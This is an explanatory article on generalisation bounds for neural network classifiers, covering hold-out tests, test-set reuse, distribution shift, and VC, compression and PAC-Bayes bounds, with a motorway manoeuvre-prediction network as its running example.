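# Generalisation bounds for neural network classifiers of behaviour, and what they guarantee about unseen scenarios

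## What does a generalisation bound say, and how is the simplest one derived?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how often a trained predictor will err on cases it has not seen before. Statisticians compute it from a sample of recorded cases, and it applies to new cases from the same source. Such bounds matter when a predictor has to learn from examples because nobody can write down the correct answers in advance, and when wrong answers do harm.

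In driving, for example, a car on a motorway must predict what each neighbouring vehicle may do in the next three seconds. Suppose a neighbour can only keep its lane, move left, move right or brake hard. A neural network takes in the positions and speeds of the vehicles around the car and marks each of the neighbour's manoeuvres as possible or impossible. The car keeps clear of the manoeuvres marked possible and disregards the rest. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, describe a neural network as a function built from many simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the recorded examples. The simplest bound can be derived without these details, by treating the network as a black box whose answer to each input is either right or wrong.

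The input to the network is a *scenario*. A case is a scenario paired with the manoeuvre that followed it. The *sample* is the set of n recorded cases that engineers use to train, adjust or test the network.

### Misses, error rates and the two Greek letters

The network can make two kinds of error. If the neighbour does something the network marked as impossible, that is a false negative, or *miss*, and the car has no plan for it. If the network marks as possible something the neighbour could not have done, that is a false positive, and the car drives more cautiously than it needs to. A recording shows only the manoeuvre that happened, not the others that were possible, so engineers can use it to count misses but not false positives. A network that marks everything as possible never misses but is useless, so a low miss rate means little unless we also know how much the network rules out.

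Learning theory scores each prediction with a *loss*, which here is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The *empirical error rate* is the average loss over the recorded cases, so k misses in n cases give k/n. The *true error rate*, p, is the probability of a miss on a new case. Nobody can observe p, because nobody knows D, the distribution of motorway scenarios and what follows them. The theory assumes that the cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that each case is a separate draw from the same D.

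A generalisation bound has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most ε". *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) treats such statements as confidence intervals. Here ε limits the share of future cases that the network gets wrong, while δ applies to the test already carried out and is the probability of drawing a sample so lucky that this limit is false. If a thousand teams each tested a network on fresh cases and computed a bound with δ = 0.01, on average up to ten of them would report a false bound, and those teams would have no way of knowing it.

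So the 99% confidence applies to the bound, not to the network's accuracy, and a small δ does not make up for a large ε. Even when the bound is true, ε = 0.046% allows one miss in about 2,170 cases. A car that met one new case per second could average a miss every 36 minutes without violating the bound.

### The hold-out bound after a clean test

For the simplest bound, engineers keep n cases out of training, finish the network, and only then test it on these *hold-out data*. Suppose it makes no errors.

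A single hold-out case passes without a miss with probability 1 − p. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all n cases pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Now suppose that the network is in truth worse than some limit ε. A clean test then had a probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. It remains to pick the ε at which this probability equals the tolerated failure probability:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varepsilon = 1-\delta^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

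The inequality at the end follows from $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$, and it loosens the bound very little when ε is small. A network whose true miss rate exceeds this ε has a probability below δ of passing the test without a miss. Someone who declares "at most ε" after every clean test will therefore be wrong with probability less than δ, for any network and any D.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, a clean test gives ε = 0.046%, since ln 100 is about 4.6. A network with a true miss rate of 0.1% would pass all 10,000 cases about once in 22,000 attempts, and one with a rate of 0.05% would pass in 0.67% of attempts, so the test excludes both at the chosen confidence. A network with a rate of 0.01% would pass 37% of the time, so the test cannot distinguish it from a perfect one. At δ = 0.05 the logarithm is almost exactly 3, which gives the statisticians' shortcut known as the *rule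 of three*: if there are no errors in n trials, the error rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence.

Lowering δ also takes far fewer extra hold-out cases than lowering ε by the same factor. Because δ enters the formula through a logarithm, going from δ = 0.01 to one in a million only triples ε for the same number of cases. Halving ε at the same δ takes twice as many cases.

### When the test turns up misses

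With k misses the argument is the same, only with a longer sum. The probability that a network with true miss rate p makes k misses or fewer is the lower tail of the binomial distribution, and it shrinks as p grows. So one raises the candidate rate until a result this good would have been a fluke of probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,\varepsilon^{j}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-j} = \delta.$$

The solution is the upper limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It generally has no simple closed form, but a computer can find it quickly. For five misses in 10,000 cases and δ = 0.01, it is about 0.13%. At that rate, the expected number of misses is about 13, and five or fewer occur only 1% of the time. Setting k = 0 gives the clean-test formula. Many published Clopper–Pearson intervals split δ between an upper and a lower limit, which raises the upper limit slightly (to 0.053% for the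 clean test).

Langford calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because it fails with probability exactly δ for any network whose true error rate is large enough. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) applies the same inversion to an engineering problem similar to the motorway one, bounding the probability that a system leaves its computed reachable region.

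Textbook treatments often use Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 instead, because it gives a formula one can write down. The probability that the empirical rate falls short of the true one by t or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to δ gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For five misses this comes to about 1.6%, twelve times the exact bound from the same data. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it always allows for the largest possible variance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. At a miss rate of 0.13%, the variance is about 190 times smaller. The ratio between the two bounds also grows with more data, because after a test with no misses the exact bound falls as 1/n and Hoeffding's falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reaching 0.046% with Hoeffding's formula and no misses would take about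 10.9 million hold-out cases, while the exact bound needs 10,000.

There are formulas in between that take the small variance into account. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) notes that Bernstein's inequality improves on Hoeffding's for this reason. Langford gives one in the same spirit,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2k}{n}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

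which yields 0.21% for five misses. The other habit, treating the number of misses as normally distributed and adding a couple of standard deviations, errs on the dangerous side. After a clean test the estimated standard deviation is zero and so is the resulting "bound". *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such approximations in tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred questions, but what counts is the number of errors more than the number of cases, and a good predictor produces few errors even in a large test.

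Upper limits on the miss rate for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01:

| Misses | Observed rate | Exact binomial | Langford's formula | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.046% | 0.092% | 1.52% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.21% | 1.57% | 0.10% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.69% | 0.81% | 2.02% | 0.66% |

For a poor predictor, the exact limit and Hoeffding's are close. With 2,000 misses in 10,000, the exact limit is 20.9% and Hoeffding's is 21.5%. A predictor safe enough to use in a car would have a much lower error rate, and at such rates only the exact calculation makes proper use of the data.

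### The price of choosing among networks

So far the engineers had one network, but in practice they train many, with different architectures and settings, and keep the one that does best. If they use the hold-out data to choose it, the bound as derived no longer applies.

Suppose the engineers have 1,000 candidates, each with a true miss rate of 0.05%. Each has a 0.67% chance of passing 10,000 cases without a miss, so about seven will pass by luck. The engineers pick one of the seven, apply the clean-test formula and announce a miss rate of at most 0.046%. This bound is false because the true rate is 0.05%, and with so many candidates to choose from, such an error was nearly certain from the start.

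The repair is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. With K candidates, each gets a failure probability of δ/K, and the K failures together then have a probability of at most δ. After a clean test,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\ln K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For K = 1,000, the limit rises from 0.046% to about 0.115% after a clean test, and from 0.13% to about 0.225% after a test with five misses. Because the clean-test limit grows only with the logarithm of K, a million candidates would raise it to just 0.18%. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same method to make K statements at once about a single network. It sorts the network's predictions into K bins by confidence and computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin at δ/K, so that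 all the intervals hold together with confidence 1 − δ.

The engineers could also split the hold-out data, choosing on 5,000 cases and testing the winner on the other 5,000. A clean test on the second half gives a limit of 0.092%, below the 0.115% obtained without splitting. An even split gives a tighter clean-test limit whenever K exceeds 1/δ, which is 100 here. But the choice is then based on fewer cases, so it may be worse.

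### Repeated use of one test set

The union bound assumes that the list of K networks was fixed before anyone looked at the hold-out results. In practice, a team tends to test a network, study the score, change something and test again, so each later network depends on the test data through the earlier scores.

*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) quantifies the difference. If the networks do not depend on the test scores, $\ln(2T/\delta)/(2t^2)$ test cases are enough to estimate the true error rates of T networks to within a margin t, with failure probability δ across all T. For 100 networks, a margin of one percentage point and δ = 0.01, that is about 50,000 cases. If each network depends on the scores of earlier ones, the safe approach is to use a fresh test set for each round, which multiplies the total by T,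 to about five million.

The union bound still applies, but the guarantee weakens because K must include every network that the team *might* have built had the scores come out differently. A test on 10,000 cases has 10,001 possible results, each of which could lead to a different next network. Over 100 rounds, that gives around 10,001 to the power 99 possibilities, and even a clean final test then guarantees only a miss rate below about 9%. If the team learns only whether each new network beat the best one so far, each round has two possible results instead of 10,001, and the limit falls to 0.74%. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the team learns less from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) builds on similar ideas. It gives guarantees based on description length, and an algorithm that lets analysts check many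 successive hypotheses against one hold-out set without overfitting to it.

These are worst cases, and several groups have measured how much reusing a test set matters in practice. The best-known results are from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues made new test sets for both, using the original image sources and labelling procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. If the later models had merely adapted to the old test images, their advantage should have shrunk on the new ones. Instead it grew, with each point gained on the old images corresponding to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images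 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, in other words that the source had changed.

That study's design could not separate the effect of reuse from that of a change of source. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, came closer by analysing 120 competitions on the platform Kaggle, which scores every entry on a public part of the test set during the competition and on a private part afterwards. In most competitions the split is random, so both parts have the same source and a gap between the scores points to reuse or chance. With up to 35,000 entries per competition, the gaps that might stem from reuse were typically below one percentage point, even among the top entries. The outliers with large gaps had very small test sets, one with only 90 cases, or splits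 that were not random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

A controlled experiment supports this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing training settings by their score on the test set with choosing them by their score on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.7 to 1.6 points on two smaller benchmarks, but barely changed the ranking of the models. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no gain, nearly always because both methods had picked the same settings. This fits the explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) that models trained for the same task make much the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them gives far fewer than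 a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. However, Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings per run, and they acknowledge that a search that learns from earlier scores could have a larger effect.

These results are more reassuring for people choosing an image classifier than for people testing a motorway predictor. An inflation of 0.1 percentage points is small when the error rate is 5%, but it is about twice the 0.046% limit in the worked example. The inflation would probably shrink along with the error rate, since there is less random scatter to exploit, but neither the ImageNet replication nor the 2026 experiment tested error rates anywhere near that low. A team that wants to claim 0.046% should test once, on data it has not used before, or adjust the formula to account for its choices.

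### The new case must come from the same source

The ImageNet result also shows that a change in the source of the data can be a larger danger than sampling error. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% on the old test set to 72% on the new one, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error accounts for only about one percentage point at 95% confidence. Nobody could have predicted the drop from a bound computed on the old test set. Such bounds were still correct, because they apply only to images drawn from the same source as that set, and the new images were not.

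Stated in full, the assumption behind the hold-out bound is this. There is a single distribution D over pairs of a scenario and the manoeuvre that follows. The n hold-out cases are independent draws from D, and the network was complete before anyone ran it on them. The case that the car is about to meet is one more independent draw from the same D. Nothing else is necessary: D can have any shape, the network can be of any kind, and neither has to be understood. (Bounds computed from the training data itself, which save the hold-out cases, need more than this.)

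The derivation relies on independence when it multiplies the probabilities. If each case appeared ten times in the hold-out data, 10,000 rows would contain only 1,000 separate cases, and the correct upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors would be 0.46%. One of the Kaggle outliers had roughly 4,000 test cases that came from the brain recordings of seven people. Langford uses the example of predicting rain and notes that independence is not quite true of the weather but is a reasonable approximation for days far enough apart.

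The calculation limits p, the miss rate under D, and p is the car's miss rate only if the car's next scenario also comes from D. Langford calls the independent draws from D the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory, and Park and colleagues explicitly restrict their guarantees to the case where the test and training distributions are the same. More hold-out data cannot show whether the next scenario will come from D, because they come from the same recordings as the training data. A network can pass on them without a miss, and the car can then encounter traffic on another motorway or in another year for which the calculation gives no limit.

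## Can a bound be computed from the training data itself?

A hold-out bound requires engineers to keep back some cases, which the network then never learns from. On a motorway, the unusual cases are the hardest to collect and the most useful for training, so engineers may want to train on every case and compute the bound from those same cases. Statisticians have known since the 1970s how to do this in principle. For neural networks, however, most of the resulting bounds on the error rate were above 100%, and the rest are much looser than the bound from a modest hold-out test.

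### Why a low training error proves nothing by itself

A predictor could be just a lookup table that stores every recorded scenario with the manoeuvre that followed. When a recorded scenario comes up again, the table marks that manoeuvre as possible. In any other scenario, it marks every manoeuvre as impossible. This predictor has no misses on the training data but misses nearly every new case.

The hold-out derivation fails on training data because $(1-p)^n$ is the probability that a network chosen beforehand passes all n cases, whereas training chooses the network by its performance on those cases. The same problem arises when testing 1,000 candidates on one hold-out set, except that here the candidates are all the networks that training could have produced.

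The classical repair is *uniform convergence*: limit the gap between the true and the empirical error rate for every network in a class H at once, and the limit will hold for whichever network training selects. For a finite class, the union bound over its |H| networks and Hoeffding's inequality together give, with confidence 1 − δ,

$$p(h) \le \hat p(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } H,$$

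where p(h) is the true error rate of network h and $\hat p(h)$ its error rate on the n training cases. Petersen and Zech derive a second benefit from the two-sided version. If training finds the network with the lowest empirical error in the class, its true error exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most twice the gap.

One formula can hold for every distribution, including those with many kinds of case that never turn up in the sample. Petersen and Zech explain this with the example of a coffee drinker who avoids coffee that costs less than a euro. He has no data on cheap coffee and would misjudge it, but that adds little to his error rate because he hardly ever drinks it.

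A network with real-valued weights belongs to an infinite class, for which ln |H| is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis got round this in 1971 by counting only the different patterns of hits and misses that the class can produce on a sample. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set of cases on which all $2^d$ patterns occur. Beyond d cases the number of patterns grows only polynomially, and the gap is at most

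$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(d\,\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, showed that for such networks with W weights in L layers, d is at most of order WL log W and can reach order WL log(W/L).

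*Rademacher complexity* measures the class on the actual sample. Toss a fair coin for each case, write $\sigma_i$ = +1 or −1 for the result, and find the network whose misses match the tosses best. With $\ell_i(h)$ = 1 if network h misses case i and 0 otherwise, the complexity and the resulting limit on the gap are

$$\hat{\mathfrak R} = \mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\,\ell_i(h)\right],\qquad \text{gap}\le 2\hat{\mathfrak R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

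A class that can fit pure noise has a high complexity, and one that cannot has a low one.

A hypothetical neural network for motorway driving has 21 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 17 outputs, each marking a typical movement as possible or impossible. It has 6,673 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and engineers train it on 63,786 cases. Even if d were no larger than the number of weights, the VC formula with δ = 0.01 would give an upper bound of 182 percentage points on the gap. Lowering that bound to one point would take about 8.4 billion cases.

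Petersen and Zech derive a similar result by covering the set of networks with finitely many small balls and applying the finite-class bound to the centres. Their bound on the gap grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of weights to cases. They stress that this is only an upper limit and does not prove that large networks cannot learn.

### Networks that can memorise anything

A 2017 experiment showed that the classical bounds explain little about why large networks learn in practice. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs with random ones. A standard network with about 1.6 million weights still reached a training error of zero. On new images it was wrong 90% of the time, the same as guessing among ten classes. With the real labels, the same architecture classified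 about 86% of new images correctly, without the usual measures against overfitting.

A bound that depends only on the architecture and the sample size has the same value in both runs. The true gap in the random-label run was 90 points, so the bound must be at least about that large, which makes it useless for the run with real labels. A class that can produce any pattern of correct and incorrect predictions on the sample has a Rademacher complexity of 1/2, and the bound includes twice the complexity, so the bound on the gap is at least 100%.

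Theorists therefore looked for a property of the trained network, not of the whole class, that separates the two runs. One candidate was the size of the weights relative to the *margin*, the amount by which the output for the correct class exceeds the highest other output. If small weights produce large margins, small changes to the input cannot flip the answer. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this into a theorem. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, restate its main term, which for inputs of bounded length and a required margin γ is of the order

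$$\frac{1}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert A_\ell\rVert\;\left(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\lVert (A_\ell-M_\ell)^{\top}\rVert_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\lVert A_\ell\rVert^{2/3}}\right)^{3/2}.$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the weight matrix of layer ℓ, and its spectral norm $\lVert A_\ell\rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The sum measures how far the weights have moved from reference values $M_\ell$ fixed in advance, such as the values before training. The error rate is at most this gap plus the share of training cases with a margin of γ or less. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky found that margins, relative to the weights, were smaller after training on random labels than on real ones, so the measure depended on the labels.

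These bounds were still far too large, and Ledent and colleagues describe them as largely vacuous. An older variant they discuss is of order $\sqrt{L\prod\lVert A_\ell\rVert_F^2/n}$, where $\lVert A_\ell\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights of a layer. For the motorway network, this would come to 1.04, or more than 100%, before dividing by the margin, if every matrix stretched all the directions it transmits by a factor of exactly one and inputs had length at most one. The values for trained networks are much larger, because minimising the usual training loss keeps increasing the weights. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, computed a more recent norm-based bound for two image classifiers. The bound on the error rate was 314 million percent for a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 4 × 10²¹ percent for a larger one on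 CIFAR-10. The measured error rates were 0.5% and 5.8%.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that better norms might not help. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, they first showed that the weight norms in several bounds grow with the number of training cases, so the bounds can get worse with more data while the test error falls. They then constructed a task in which a network has to decide which of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions a point lies on. The trained network did this well on new points. They moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points are as typical a sample as the originals, but the network got almost all of them wrong.

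Even if the class contains only networks that training tends to produce, a uniform bound has to hold for all of them on nearly every sample, including this network paired with the moved points. For that pair, the true error is near zero and the empirical error is near 100%, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points. This argument applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions. It doesn't rule out one-sided bounds, because in the example the empirical error is higher than the true error, which would not hurt a safety claim.

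### Paying for a network by the bit

The union bound does not have to divide δ equally. Before seeing any data, fix a code that assigns each network a string of bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. A network whose string has B bits then gets the share $\delta\,2^{-B}$. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the shares add up to at most δ, even if the class is infinite. Setting Hoeffding's $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to this share and solving for t gives the *compression bound*, also called the Occam bound:

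$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{B\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. A huge network may have a small generalisation gap if a short string can describe the trained network, but a memorised set of random labels has no short description.

The obvious code for the motorway network stores each of its 6,673 weights in 8 bits, so B = 53,384. With n = 63,786 and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most 54 percentage points. If the network had no misses on the training data, the exact clean-test formula with $\delta\,2^{-B}$ in place of δ would give a tighter bound, an error rate of at most 44%. A hold-out test with the same number of cases bounds the error rate at 0.007% if there are no misses and 0.02% if there are five.

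The bound depends mainly on the number of bits needed to describe the network per training case, which here is 0.84. To certify an error rate of at most 1% with no training errors, the engineers would have to describe the whole network in about 918 bits, or one bit for every seven weights. Rounding the weights more coarsely will not shorten the description enough, so they would have to train a network with only a few dozen adjustable numbers.

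*Sample compression* describes the network by training cases instead of weights. If an algorithm can rebuild the network from a few of the cases, the others serve almost as a test set, and the bound needs a correction only for how those few were chosen. Under the version of the theorem that Bazinet and colleagues use, a motorway network rebuilt from 100 of its 63,786 cases would have a gap of at most 7.7 points. *Pick-To-Learn*, a training method designed for such bounds, starts from very few cases and keeps adding those that the current network handles worst.

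### PAC-Bayes: a prior, a posterior and the distance between them

A weight stored in 8 bits may be more precise than it needs to be. If the network works just as well when its weights are slightly off, a rougher description is enough. PAC-Bayes theory, which McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, makes use of this by replacing the single network with a probability distribution over networks. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", with δ for the "probably" and ε for the "approximately".)

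The *prior* P is a distribution over networks that the engineers fix before they see the data, for example random weights centred on the starting values. The *posterior* Q is the distribution they end up with after training, for example the trained weights plus some random noise. To make a prediction, one draws a network from Q. With confidence 1 − δ, for all Q at once,

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,p(h)\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,\hat p(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\Vert P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}.$$

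The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL replaces B ln 2. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as Q concentrates on networks that were improbable under P. If Q is a single network with prior probability $2^{-B}$, the KL term equals B ln 2 and the bound matches the compression bound, apart from a small logarithmic term.

More noise in Q generally makes the KL term smaller but also causes more errors. If the motorway engineers want a gap of at most five points, then under the theorem the KL can be at most about 308, or 0.046 per weight. If the prior and posterior have normally distributed noise of the same width, a typical weight can move only 0.3 standard deviations of that noise from its starting value. The network would therefore have to classify well even with noise on each weight about three times as large as the change made by training.

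The guarantee applies to the randomised predictor, which draws new weights for each case, not to the single trained network a car maker would install. Extending the guarantee to that single network usually loosens the bound.

### Which error rates have been certified?

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) produced the first well-known usable bounds for modern networks, in *Computing nonvacuous generalization bounds for deep (stochastic) neural networks*. They trained a network with 600 hidden units and about 470,000 weights to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images, then adjusted the noise in Q to make the bound as small as possible. The KL term was 5,144 and the certified error rate was 16.1%, against a measured 3.4% for the randomised network. They used a version of the theorem that accounts for the small variance of rare errors; the square-root formula would have given about 24%.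 For random labels, the bound exceeded 100%, as it should.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined PAC-Bayes with compression. They trained networks in a low-dimensional subspace of the weights, so they only had to encode a short list of coordinates. Using CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, they certified an error rate of at most 58.2%. They lowered the bound to 16.6% by training the prior on part of the data and computing the bound on the rest.

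Data-dependent priors of this kind account for most of the tight results since then, and they are closer to hold-out testing than they look. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on 60% or 70% of their CIFAR-10 training images, added noise to the weights, and computed a PAC-Bayes bound of 14.0%, against a measured error of 11.3%. The KL term was only 1.6, so the second stage of training had changed almost nothing, and the remaining images served mainly to test the network from the first stage. Their best compression bound on CIFAR-10 likewise came from an adjustment that improved the pretrained network marginally, if at all.

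The first error bounds for language models were barely below 100%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on web pages containing about nine billion tokens, the word fragments such models process. They certified that the model picks the wrong next token at most about 96% of the time. Random guessing among the 50,257 possible tokens is wrong 99.998% of the time.

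Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got much closer to the measured values by leaving most of the model out of the description. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion weights, and trained it on tasks where a program can check the answer. They first trained a "teacher" without limiting its description length, then trained a "student" to imitate it by adjusting only 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. For translating questions into database queries, the description took 7,987 bits, or 0.003 bits for each of the 2,544,390 questions in the sample. Measured accuracy rose from 4% before training to 64%, and the certified accuracy was 56%. The samples for the other three subjects, mathematics, programming and general knowledge, were smaller, at about 440,000 to 505,000 tasks.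 Across all four subjects, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy.

| Work | Network and task | Training cases | Certified error rate | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | 600 hidden units, MNIST in two groups | 55,000 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | randomised network, MNIST | 60,000, some for the prior | 2.3% | 0.8% |
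| Bazinet and colleagues | randomised network, CIFAR-10 | 50,000, most for the prior | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B, database queries | 2,544,390 | 44% | 36% |

This calculation does not count the four billion original weights because they were fixed beforehand, but that is valid only if they were fixed independently of the sample. Some of the questions come from public collections such as MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and if the original model's training included them, the theorem would not strictly apply. Zhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has shown that such short descriptions are possible for much larger models without a loss of performance.

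A second theorem in the same work covers tasks that played no part in choosing the model, and for these the description length drops out of the formula. By that theorem, 4,096 fresh questions would be enough for a margin of 2.4 points, smaller than any margin obtained from the hundreds of thousands or millions of training questions.

### Do tight bounds explain anything?

Lotfi and colleagues titled their 2022 paper *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, dispute that such bounds can explain generalisation. They argue that a measure that explains why networks generalise should stay roughly constant when a change in training doesn't affect the test error, and that many measures fail this test.

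One example is the path norm, which adds up the products of the weights along every route through the network. Zhang and Louis trained a 50-layer image network on small pictures of clothing with two standard optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights. With the same step size, the path norm started near 100,000 under one optimiser and fell steadily as the amount of data grew. Under the other, it started near 0.1 and moved up and down. The test error hardly differed between the two. They also prove that in networks with certain normalisation layers, a suitable training schedule can make the weights arbitrarily large while the network computes the same function at every step.

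Compression bounds are less erratic, but Zhang and Louis criticise them for two reasons. First, the compressed network makes many errors on its training data, and this training error rises with more data until it follows the test error. Much of the bound is therefore a measured error rate, and only a small part comes from the theory. Second, the complexity term stays almost flat as the sample grows, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, although a measure that explained generalisation should reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with more data.

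Zhang and Louis also anticipate the objections that a good measure should perhaps react to the optimiser, since it does influence which network training produces, and that newer measures already correct for the scale of the weights. They answer that their tests include measures with this correction and cases where the predictions stay the same. They instead favour a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data, which did rank datasets by difficulty. But they concede that this bound relies on an approximation by a different kind of model, cannot reflect the optimiser's effect, and limits the error of a randomly drawn classifier.

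Rescaling the weights can repair some of the fragility. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, consider a network with a single hidden unit that computes $w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$. Multiplying $w_1$ by a positive number λ and dividing $w_2$ by λ leaves the output unchanged, but the KL term grows like λ² for large λ. They show that the bound can use the scaling with the smallest KL term, and give an algorithm that finds it. In their experiments, this typically cut the KL term to a quarter of its original value and halved the bound, and it moved some bounds from above 100% to below.

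For a safety claim, the better defence of a bound is that it can be true without explaining anything. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that their bound depends only on the model's prior probability and measured performance, not on how it was trained. If one version of a network is certified to have an error rate of at most 20% and another at most 200%, both statements are correct and the engineers can use the first. Such fragility makes the bound a poor guide to how networks learn, but it does not make the bound false. Zhang and Louis criticise these bounds as explanations and do not claim to have found a false certificate.

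In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to explain generalisation. They divide the training data into 40 blocks, train on the first, record how many bits the network needs to encode the labels of the second, add the second to the training data, and so on. They then sum these bits and subtract the number that the final network needs for the same labels. Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the result correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of how much information the weights hold about the data.

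This correlation is strong, but some relation to the final test error is expected. Each block is new to the network when it is scored, so the method is a series of small hold-out tests inside the training data.

The theorem that accompanies the experiment provides no usable limit. It concerns m training cases and n test cases split at random from a common pool, and it excludes only numbers of test errors whose probability lies below a threshold. That threshold is smaller than one divided by the number of possible splits. But if the pool contains n wrong answers, the probability that a random split puts them all among the test cases is exactly one divided by the number of splits. So the theorem never excludes an error rate of 100% on the test cases, whatever the 40 blocks show. (A similar calculation gives the same result when there are training errors.)

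### What a safety claim can use

Bazinet and colleagues offer a way to certify a network as it is, without noise or compression. They train a second, simpler network for which a good bound exists, and count how often the two disagree on new inputs. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so

$$p(\text{network}) \le p(\text{simple network}) + \Pr(\text{the two disagree}).$$

Counting disagreements requires fresh inputs and the exact binomial limit from the hold-out bound, but no labels. The best certified error rates were 1.8% on MNIST and 17.4% on CIFAR-10, for networks with measured error rates of 0.5% and 5.8%. But both relied on held-out labels, because the simple network was trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest. Without held-out labels, the best certified rates were 3.5% and 28.1%.

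The disagreement count used about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images. If those images had been labelled and the network had misclassified 5.8% of them, the ordinary hold-out bound on its error rate would have been about 6.4%. Counting disagreements instead of errors makes sense where labels are expensive, as in medicine. But motorway recordings need no separate labelling, because they show what the neighbouring vehicle did three seconds later.

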